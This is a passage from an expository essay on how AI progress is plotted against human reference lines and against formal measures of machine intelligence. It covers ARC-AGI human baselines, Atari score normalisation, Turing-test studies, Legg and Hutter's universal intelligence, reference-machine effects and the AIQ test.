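A small sample leaves the height of the line uncertain. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 3 points with 25 people and 1.5 with 100. A 95 percent range extends about two standard errors each way, so with 25 people the true average could lie about 6 points above or below the line. If the frontier rises 6 points a year, the date it crosses the line is uncertain by about a year in each direction.

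Researchers can also keep recruiting until the average settles. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI agents playing a character stay consistent, recruited people in five waves and stopped at 63 because no wave had changed the averages significantly. This check is weaker than it sounds because it compared each enlarged pool with the pool before it, and ten newcomers would have to be very unusual to shift the average of 53 people. It also can't detect bias in the recruiting. *PICon* used snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know, and acknowledges that this limits how representative its participants are.

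### Which statistic becomes the human line

Studies usually use the average human result, but many use the best. *TasteVal* had at least two experts attempt each task and set the human line at the better attempt. Suppose two experts score 60 and 40 on one task, then 40 and 60 on another. Each expert averages 50, but the human line is 60, which is what a team would score if it always knew whose attempt to use.

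A best-result line also rises with the number of people. If each person has a 30 percent chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one person solves it is 51 percent with two people and 97 percent with ten.

The puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmarks, created by the AI researcher François Chollet, illustrate both problems. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the human line for the first benchmark's private puzzles was based on only two people, who scored 97 and 98 percent and together solved every puzzle. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten random online participants tried each of the public puzzles, and 98.8 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one participant. That percentage would probably have been higher with a thousand people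 per puzzle, according to the study.

For the second version, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested a much larger panel of 407 people in a conference room, over 515 sessions of 90 minutes each. Participants received $115 to $150 a session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. A puzzle can have more than one test grid, and a person fully solves it only by getting every grid right. The panel's results gave at least four possible human lines.

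| How the results are combined | Human line |
|---|---|
| Share of all attempts at test grids that succeeded, including puzzles later dropped | 62% |
| Share of attempts at test grids that succeeded, as reported after the puzzles were selected | 66% |
| Share of attempts that succeeded, combined by puzzle | 75% |
| Share of puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

A system that scores 70 percent is above two of these lines and below the other two. Averaging by puzzle can give a different result from pooling attempts. Suppose two people try one puzzle and both solve it, while ten people try another and four solve it. The average of the two success rates, 100 and 40 percent, is 70 percent, but only 6 of the 12 attempts, or 50 percent, succeeded.

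The highest line partly results from how the puzzles were selected. Chollet and colleagues kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved some or all of it within their first two attempts, and later checked that two people could complete each puzzle in the evaluation sets. The 100 percent figure establishes that the puzzles are fair to people, as intended, but does not measure what any one person would score.

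Even the time people need is uncertain. Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.7 minutes per puzzle, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next version, gives about 5 minutes. The difference would matter to anyone using human working time as the unit.

Anyone plotting these comparisons can address some of these problems by publishing how they were made. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people they tested, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same statistic as the machine's, the developer has to justify it. That rule would expose a comparison between a model's best attempt and the average person's only attempt.

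### Putting different benchmarks on one human scale

To show several benchmarks on one graph, the plotter has to convert their scores to a common scale. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* does this for benchmarks ranging from handwriting recognition to school mathematics, with results from 1998 to 2023. It sets human performance at 0 and the first AI score on each benchmark at −100. If s is a system's score, h the human score and s₀ the first AI score, the height on the graph is

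y = 100(s − h)/(h − s₀)

Suppose the first system scored 40, a later one scores 80 and people score 90. The later system's height is 100 × (−10)/50, or −20. If a second study finds that people score 95, the height falls to 100 × (−15)/55, or about −27. If systems gain 5 points a year, they will also take three years to match people instead of two.

The first AI score affects the slope. Suppose the first system scored 80 on a second benchmark where people also score 90. A gain of 5 points there raises the line by 50 units, compared with 10 units on the original benchmark. Benchmarks that start when machines already score nearly as well as people will therefore show steep progress, even if the machines improve no faster than before.

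The formula also leaves little room above zero. A perfect score of 100 reaches only +20 if people score 90, and about +9 if they score 95. Because the formula only shifts and stretches the raw scores, any unequal steps between them stay unequal.

Researchers who train programs to play Atari video games use a different formula, in which random play is 0 and human play is 100:

score = 100 × (agent − random)/(human − random)

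This scale has a more useful zero, which is the score of a program that presses buttons at random and so shows no skill. But scores above zero depend on the human used in the formula. For years that human was a games tester whose scores DeepMind published in 2015. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester's scores with world records, which they found for 58 of 61 games.

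Rainbow, one of the best programs of the time, had a median score of about 200 percent on the old scale, which made it seem twice as good as a person. The median world record on that scale was about 4,400 percent. When Toromanoff and colleagues rescaled the scores so that each world record counted as 100 percent, the median of Rainbow's published results fell to 4.2 percent, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games.

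For example, in a hypothetical game where random play scores 100, the tester 1,100, the record holder 41,100 and the program 2,100, the program gets 200 percent on the old scale and 4.9 percent on the new one.

The machine's playing conditions also mattered. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, such as having the game randomly repeat some of the program's actions so that it could not succeed by memorizing a route. With play limited to 30 minutes, its median score was 2.6 percent. Rainbow beat no records when play stopped after five minutes, but beat three when there was no limit. Record holders had often played for hours, so short games were unfair to the program. But some games can go on forever once a program learns not to die, and scores in those games depend mostly on how long the experimenters let it run. For those games, the researchers capped the score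 at 200 percent of the record when they calculated the mean.

Programs later beat the tester in all 57 games of the usual set, and their developers claimed superhuman performance. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) rejected the claim for the same reason as Toromanoff and colleagues and argued for using human records as the reference in every game. Records are the better reference for superhuman performance, but they don't show one person's level, because each was set by whoever did best at that game, and more people have played the popular games.

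### The Turing test as a yearly score

Games and puzzles test particular skills, while Turing's test compares a machine with a whole person in conversation. Researchers can graph the results by recording how often judges mistake the machine for a human, rather than only whether it passes.

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a public online Turing test. With its best prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for people and 22 percent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which each judge talked to either a person or a machine. GPT-4 passed as human 54 percent of the time, and people did 67 percent of the time.

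In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) returned to Turing's original arrangement, in which each judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time. They analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes, played by psychology students and paid online workers. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, so it seemed more human to them than the people it competed with. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B was chosen 56 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

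Both models had a paragraph of instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of its games, half its score with the persona. LLaMa, also using the persona, won 65 percent of its games when the judges were online workers but 45 percent when they were students.

Joining 49.7, 54 and 73 percent in one line would be a mistake, because the human references differ. Real people achieved 66 or 67 percent in the earlier studies, while the reference in the 2025 study was 50 percent because the judge had to choose which of two participants was the person. A rate above 50 percent in that study also has no clear meaning as a level of intelligence, since it shows only that the machine fit the judges' idea of a person better than the real people did.

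Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent, less than Turing might have hoped. Some correctly identified the machine because it knew too much, or the person because the person had made a mistake. To pass, a more capable machine would have to hide more of its ability, so the win rate is a poor vertical axis for intelligence, though it is a good measure of whether machines can impersonate people.

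### Mental age

IQ tests have an advantage over most AI benchmarks because their publishers have already given the questions to large, carefully chosen samples of people. In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave the verbal part of a Wechsler test for young children to ConceptNet 4, a database of common-sense facts built at MIT. They wrote short programs to turn the questions into a form the system could process.

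IQ compares a child with others of the same age, but a program has no relevant age. Ohlsson and colleagues therefore scored ConceptNet's answers several times, assuming a different age each time. The same answers gave a verbal IQ of 100, which is average, at age four, 88 at five, and 72, which is very low, at seven.

ConceptNet's scores varied widely across the subtests. On a scale where the average child scores 10, it scored 13 for vocabulary and for finding what two things have in common, but 7 for comprehension and for guessing a word from clues. A verbal IQ combines three of the five subtests. Compared with four-year-olds, ConceptNet ranked in the 79th percentile when its three best subtests were used and in the 21st when its three worst were used.

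ConceptNet's mistakes were also unlike a child's. One of the researchers' practice questions described a big yellowish-brown African cat with a mane. ConceptNet's first answer was "dog", and its other answers included "farm" and "home". Ohlsson and colleagues rejected the conclusion that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old.

Nothing in the study suggests that the program's mental age grows by one year each year, an extrapolation that would take it from four in 2012, when the tested version came out, to 18 in 2026. The researchers also tested a version from 2010, and its overall results were similar. On one subtest the newer version did worse, scoring 13 to the older version's 19.

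The idea looks even worse when older programs are included. Evans's program from the 1960s performed at about the level of American high school students on geometric analogies. A line from his program to ConceptNet would show machines losing more than ten years of mental age in half a century. The two programs were given different tests, but reporting both results as mental ages hides that difference.

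### Ten abilities in one score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid such narrow comparisons by testing many abilities at once. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying which test results tend to go together. Each of the ten abilities contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

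| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

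The total rose by 30 points in two years. A straight line at that pace would reach 100 in 2028, but the scores for the separate abilities give less reason to expect that. GPT-5 is 43 points short of 100, and 23 of those points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it scored no better than GPT-4. The abilities that produced most of the rise have less room to improve, and two have already reached their maximum scores.

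Equal weights are simple, but human psychology does not require them. Leaving out memory storage and rescaling the rest would raise GPT-5's score to 63 percent. Scoring each model by its weakest ability instead of its average would give both models zero, and the graph would show no progress. A scorer might choose this method because a person who could form no new memories would struggle in most jobs.

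*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of definitions of AGI, credits this approach with drawing on a century of test construction and naming its human reference precisely. It objects that the underlying theory cannot justify the choices Hendrycks and colleagues had to make about how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them and what counts as a pass. The definition also leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when suitably prompted. Jones and Bergen's results with and without a persona show how large the effect of prompting can be.

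Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. The objection is serious because the scale's top score of 100 stands for an educated adult. Unless such adults take the same tests, nobody knows whether a typical one would score 100 or lose points for slow arithmetic or forgotten history.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed benchmark, and anyone can assess these by hand with the best tests available at the time. This flexibility protects the definition from systems that merely learn one set of questions, but it makes scores harder to plot by year, because a score from 2025 and one from 2028 may come from different tests. They also say that their score does not directly predict automation, so the year it reaches 100 would not necessarily be the year office workers are replaced.

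### Ranking a system among people

Burnell and colleagues propose ranking a system within a sample of people instead of counting its points. They use their own list of ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. For each faculty, researchers would give people and the system the same private tasks, then report the percentage of people the system beats. The proposal contains no measured results, and its example profiles are hypothetical. Several faculties, including the four named here, still lack good tests.

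Their profiles report the ten results separately, so a high score in mathematics can't hide a low score in memory. One level they describe is a system above the human median in all ten faculties. They say it would match at least half the sample, but that is true only of each faculty taken separately. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but a system at this level would still be more evenly capable than most people.

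Percentiles are also an uneven scale. Suppose human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. A system that improves from 70 to 80 rises from the 50th to the 84th percentile. The next 10 points take it to the 98th, and the 10 after that add only about two percentiles. Plotted as percentiles, steady progress in points would look fast near the human average and then slow almost to a stop.

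### How long machines take to cross the human range

People differ so much in most skills that "human level" is better drawn as a band than as a line. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) looked at how long programs took to cross this band. Chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov, and backgammon programs took about two. Go programs had also improved gradually through the human range but were still below the best players in January 2015. Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the world's top players, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

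The year in which programs reached "human-level chess" depends on which human they are compared with. Moravec reported that chess programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to about 2,700 in 1997. If the ratings had risen evenly, by 46 points a year, programs would have passed a player rated 1,500 in 1971, one rated 2,000 in 1982 and the champion in 1997.

Grace took the slow crossings as some evidence that general AI would also need time to get from minimally competent worker to AI researcher. She also gave reasons why it might not. Chess progress may have come mostly from faster hardware, and she estimated that doubling the hardware added only 30 to 60 rating points. A very rough calculation from brain sizes suggested that doubling the size of a human brain might add about 300. If general AI improved with hardware as brains seem to improve with size, it could cross that range much faster.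 In a few narrow tasks, such as arithmetic, machines had also crossed the human range within years.

A commenter on her post raised the better objection that chess champions differ from beginners mainly in training, so the width of the chess band is weak evidence of how far apart people are in general intelligence. The commenter suggested comparing people with equal training, which would probably give a narrower band. Grace's evidence also predates large language models and comes mostly from board games, so it supports drawing a band more strongly than any particular width for AI in general.

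### Signs that a human reference is failing

A human reference stops being informative once machines pass the best people. A percentile cannot go above 100, and a test on which people score almost perfectly saturates soon afterwards. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in the human sample, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify. A sign of saturation is that new systems tie near the top of the graph, even though they clearly differ when they compete with each other or attempt harder tasks.

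An average score can hide weak abilities. A system that scores 100 on five abilities and 40 on the other five averages 70, the same as a person who scores 70 on all ten. The person could probably do an ordinary job that needs every ability, while the system would fail wherever the weak ones matter. Whoever draws the plot can check for this by removing one ability at a time and seeing whether the crossing date moves. Plotting the weakest ability beside the average also helps.

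The human line can also shift. Scientific American describes how chess lost its importance as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue's victory, and how little attention the 2025 Turing test result received. People had adopted harder standards before machines met the old ones. The new standards may be better, but plotting machines against them changes the graph's reference, and the machines will seem to have stalled or regressed.

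People's tools can also move the human line. Suppose people with AI assistants average 70 in one year and a system scores 66. Two years later, people with better assistants average 82 and a new system scores 78. The new system is still 4 points behind, although it scores 12 points higher than the earlier system and 8 points higher than people did two years before. If the human line moves while the tasks and scoring stay the same, the plot should keep the old line, labeled with its date and conditions, and show the new one beside it.

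## Measuring machines against an ideal agent

An ideal reference could avoid the problems of a human reference line that shifts or gets overtaken, if someone can define the ideal precisely. Shane Legg, who preferred an ideal reference, had already developed one with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Their measure, universal intelligence, scores a machine by the rewards it would earn across every environment that a computer could simulate.

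### From a definition to a formula

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) condensed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of the sentence mathematically.

An agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Formally, an agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action given their interaction so far. An environment μ is likewise a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward given that interaction.

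Rewards take the place of goals. Nobody can explain a task in words to every possible machine, so the agent has to discover which actions earn rewards. Legg and Hutter use the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, guessing one head wins half the time, and either of the other guesses wins a quarter of the time. But if each coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, guessing two wins 81 percent of the time and guessing one wins only 18 percent. An intelligent player would notice the bias and switch to guessing two. The drawback is that an agent may score badly either because it can't do the task or because it never worked out what the task was.

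If we grade an agent in one environment by adding up its rewards, the result depends on when we stop. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another averages 0.2 during 80 cycles of exploration and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36. The second catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads by 936 to 900. Researchers usually deal with this by discounting later rewards, but then they have to choose a discount rate. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment has its own schedule of rewards. The agent's value in the environment, V(π, μ), is its expected total reward.

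Legg and Hutter took the "wide range of environments" to be every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those numbers and gives 58 for the fifth.

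They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. The program runs on a chosen computer or is written in a chosen programming language, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, but a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. An environment of complexity K gets a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth.

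Complexity is different from difficulty. A complex environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weighted environments by complexity because they wanted to favour agents that apply Occam's razor to their surroundings.

Universal intelligence, written with the Greek capital upsilon, multiplies an agent's value in each environment by the environment's weight and adds up the results:

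Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ in the set. The weights add up to no more than 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because chess has little weight and the machine can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards scores higher, and one that also plans ahead scores higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate planning with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward each cycle, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down. A program that maximizes only its next reward would stay at the bottom, even though climbing yields a total of 0.25 over the first two cycles and resting yields about 0.05.

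### AIXI and the top of the scale

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far, giving more weight to simpler ones and to those that make the experience more probable. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Its score is the highest because Υ is the expected reward over a weighted mixture of environments, and Hutter defined AIXI to maximize this expectation.

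No computer can run AIXI. Calculating K means finding the shortest program that works, and no general method can determine whether a shorter candidate that is still running will ever finish. Even if K were known, working through all possible futures would take impossibly long. AIXI is therefore an awkward reference for a graph, since nobody can calculate where to draw its line. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that the line lies below 1, because the possible environments include one that never gives any reward.

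They also prove that ordinary programs can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. A programmer could do this by storing AIXI's actions for enough of the early steps in a lookup table, but would first have to know those actions. Such a program would be much like Ned Block's giant lookup table, and Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would count as highly intelligent.

AIXI is the best agent on average, but not necessarily the best in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth do better than AIXI on Earth. Google's self-driving system, for example, would be better than AIXI at driving a car, though worse at other tasks.

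In a darker example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner points to $10 notes one at a time and hands over each note if the player says yes. After 12 rounds an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but in the 13th round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who says no survives. The intelligent player still scores higher on universal intelligence, because learning from experience helps in far more environments than it harms.

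Legg and Hutter expected their measure, universal intelligence, to stay the same as technology changed. Memory and arithmetic tasks once seemed to be hallmarks of intelligence but became trivial for machines. IQ compares a person with a population, and a population of machines would keep changing. An agent's universal intelligence does not depend on how other agents perform. It is based on computation, information and complexity, which Legg and Hutter thought unlikely to change. Scores from 2010 and 2030 would therefore be comparable, as long as both used the same reference machine. If scientists discovered a physical process that ordinary computers could not simulate, Legg and Hutter thought it might be possible to rebuild the definition on a broader theory of computation.

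### What the reference machine changes

Switching to another reference machine increases an environment's complexity, K, by at most the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. That length matters little for a very long string, so mathematicians often treat K as nearly independent of the machine. But the weights depend exponentially on K, so even a 10-bit imitation program can change a weight by a factor of up to 1,024.

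A toy case with three environments shows the effect. The shortest programs for the environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on the first reference machine, and 3, 2 and 1 bits long on the second.

| Environment | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

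On the first machine, A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.5625, and B scores 0.5125. On the second machine, A scores 0.2625 and B scores 0.6625. An agent that earned the full reward everywhere would score 0.875 on both machines, so the change in their scores comes entirely from how the weight is distributed.

Suppose A was the best new system of one year and B the best of the next. The frontier stays flat at 0.5625 with the first machine but more than doubles with the second. Neither system has changed, and both graphs use Legg and Hutter's formula correctly.

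### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg presented a practical version of the measure in his August 2010 talk. Brian Wang's notes list preliminary scores of 0, 277, 303, 405 and 477 for the agents tested. According to Bayesian Investor's *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), by another audience member, Legg said that much of the work on the test had been done in the previous week. He had not yet specified the set of environments, but different subsets of them gave roughly similar results. A person who tried a few environments found some easy, some very challenging and some too hard to understand.

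Legg and Veness (2011) published the finished method, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They avoided calculating K by generating programs at random, one bit at a time. The chance of producing a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n), so short programs turn up more often and the results need no separate weighting. The tester runs the agent in each sampled environment and averages the rewards. When several programs produce the same environment, all of them count towards its weight, not just the shortest.

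The programs are written in BF, a minimal language with eight instructions for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, reading, writing and looping. Legg and Veness added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol, to allow unpredictable environments. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions from an input tape. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next becomes the observation.

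Some programs never stop, and no method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness therefore allowed each program 1,000 computation steps per cycle and discarded any that took longer. About 90 percent stayed within the limit. They also discarded programs that lacked an instruction to read or to write, because the agent could not interact with them.

One bit at the start of each program determines whether its rewards are reversed. Legg and Veness ran every program both ways, so an environment that gave the agent 60 whatever it did would also give it −60, and the two would cancel. An agent that acts at random therefore has an expected score of zero, which gives the scale a natural baseline. Atari researchers also set random play to zero, but unlike AIQ, their scale needs a human score to fix the size of its unit.

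Legg and Veness tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs, but used fewer for the slowest, MC-AIXI. In the longest trials, of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the expected order. The table lists them from lowest to highest.

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | By chance |
| Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how much each action is worth in each situation |
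| Q(λ) | A more general form of Q(0) that also gives credit to earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by building a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials because it learned slowly, while the other agents stayed in the same order. The choice of trial length can therefore also change the ranking. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations for planning consistently raised its score, so AIQ can also detect improvement within a single design.

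Bayesian Investor worried that the environments might favour MC-AIXI. The worry is reasonable, since AIXI is the ideal behind both the agent and the test. Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the tape, the order of the outputs and the computation limit, and got qualitatively similar results. They also pointed out that BF was the first and only reference machine they had tried, so they had not searched for one that gave the results they wanted. But small changes to BF are a weaker check than a test in a quite different language. Lisp, which is built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists can describe briefly, and Prolog, which is built around logical rules, would favour those with a logical structure.

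### How far the choice can move a score

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that a reference machine can make almost the whole score depend on one chosen environment. He constructed a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment, giving it a weight of one half. Every other working program must start with a long string of zeros. If the string has at least ten zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than 0.001.

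Suppose the favoured environment is chess, where Deep Blue earns 0.9 and a general learning program earns 0.3. Deep Blue's overall score would be at least 0.45, while the general program's would be at most 0.151, however well it did in other environments. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter placed near the bottom, would rank far above the general program.

Hibbard also considered a finite set of environments that never return to the same state. If all environments of the same size count equally, every agent gets the same score, because the past contains no information about the future. A useful test therefore has to favour predictable environments, and the tester can't avoid deciding which kinds of predictability matter. Hibbard proposed using an ordinary programming language, setting upper and lower limits on program length, and making observations numerical. Similar actions would then often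 have similar effects, as they do in the physical world.

Legg and Hutter had mentioned the problem themselves. They expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and suggested limiting the machine's complexity. Legg and Veness added that very powerful agents such as AIXI would do well on any reference machine if they could practise on sample environments before the test.

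Results from Leike and AIXI's own creator, Hutter, make these replies less reassuring. The two showed that an AIXI designed for one reference machine can score almost as badly as possible when tested on another. In one proof, the tester looks up AIXI's first action and builds an environment that gives no reward forever if an agent starts with that action, and full reward if it starts with any other. If this environment has 99 percent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts differently can score at least 0.99. They also proved that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

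The last result depends on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. They choose some fixed behaviour and give a large weight to an environment in which any departure from it leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI with this prior follows the behaviour as long as it expects more than a very small reward from it, so it never learns that departing from it doesn't have this effect. Practice before the test would probably help an agent that kept earning nothing, since it would have a reason to try something else, but it would help a dogmatic AIXI much less if the fixed behaviour kept earning a modest reward.

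These reference machines are contrived, and the proofs do not show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real systems very differently. Still, nobody has found a principled way to exclude them. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but the distribution he needed does not exist. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine does not help either, because someone must first choose the standard.

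Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard. The practical safeguard for a graph is to choose several simple reference machines before seeing any results and plot a line for each. If the lines show progress in different years, the graph should still include them all.

### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test that could assess a person, an animal or a machine of any speed and ability. They called it an anytime test because the tester should be able to stop it at any moment and get a rough score, which would become more accurate with more time.

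An earlier model was the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and a colleague developed in the late 1990s. It asks people to continue series of letters whose complexity the testers have calculated. One of the easier series is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. People's results correlated strongly with their results on a conventional IQ test. But the C-test's questions are similar to those in typical IQ tests, and in 2003 other researchers showed that a specialized program could score reasonably well on some of those. The C-test also involves no planning, because a person's answers don't affect what comes next.

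Legg and Hutter's measure does include planning, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought it gave far too much weight to trivial environments. According to their slides, the 256 simplest environments, with a complexity of up to 8 bits, account for 0.996 of the total weight. An agent could therefore score almost perfectly without succeeding at anything complicated. This figure depends on the reference machine. In BF, three symbols already take more than 8 bits, and Legg and Veness found that a significant share of their sampled programs had at least 20 symbols.

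Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapted the test to the agent's level, so that a capable agent spends its time on environments hard enough to be informative. They also set two conditions for including an environment. The agent must always be able to influence its future rewards, which rules out inescapable traps, and an agent acting at random must have an expected reward of zero.

They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a version of Levin's Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 10-bit program that runs for about a million steps has a Kt complexity of about 30, because a million is roughly 2^20. The change excludes short programs that take extremely long to respond, and a tester can calculate this version once the running time has a limit.

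Some versions of the test give the agent a fixed amount of time in each environment instead of a fixed number of actions. In ten minutes, an agent that acts ten times a second takes 6,000 actions, while one that needs ten seconds per action takes 60. The fast agent can explore more and use what it learns more often. It could also cheat by acting at random until its score happened to be high and then doing nothing, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a way of averaging rewards that gives no advantage for stopping early.

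If a graph plotted scores from a timed test by year, an unchanged program would appear more intelligent whenever it ran on a faster computer. Legg and Hutter rejected efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. But a timed score is useful for finding out what machines can accomplish in a working day. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe defined both timed and untimed tests, which would need separate lines on the graph.

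Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the test almost never samples an environment containing other intelligent agents, because such an environment takes a very long program to describe. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledged this weakness and suggested looking for a complexity measure that includes other agents. Until someone finds one, negotiation, teaching and deception will hardly affect the score.

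### People against a simple learning program

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also took part in a 2011 comparison of people and programs, led by Insa-Cabrera. The test environments had three, six or nine randomly connected states. Rewards and punishments moved through the states along a fixed random path. According to Legg and Veness, people did no better than tabular Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation.

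Legg and Veness suspected that the environments caused this result, because simple random patterns suit an algorithm that keeps exact records, while people are used to other kinds of structure. They also objected that the researchers had not drawn the environments from a full programming language, and had estimated complexity by compressing a description of each environment with the program gzip. They considered this too far from universal intelligence to count as an approximation of it.

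The explanation is plausible, but Legg and Hutter had already raised another possibility in 2007. They noted that much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from human senses, and wondered whether people might have no more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms. Environments sampled from BF would test that idea more fairly, but people might do no better in them, since Legg and Veness themselves found many programs of 30 symbols incomprehensible.

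If a graph by year used the score in Insa-Cabrera's environments as its vertical axis, machines would have reached the human line by 1989, the year Q-learning dates from. Hardly anyone would accept that date for human-level AI. A human line on an ideal scale shows how people perform in the environments the tester chose, which may have little in common with human work.

### Universal intelligence by year

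Bayesian Investor thought in 2010 that a few more months of work could produce an AIQ score for each year's best program, along with scores for some clever people. The trend might then show when machines would reach human levels. Legg and Veness's paper doesn't plot AIQ by year, but it includes three agents with known dates: Q(λ) from 1989, HLQ(λ) from 2007 and MC-AIXI from 2010. In the longest trials, each scored higher than the one before. Three agents are too few to establish a trend, especially since Legg had helped create HLQ(λ), Veness had helped create MC-AIXI, and nobody had shown that any of the three was the best agent of its year.

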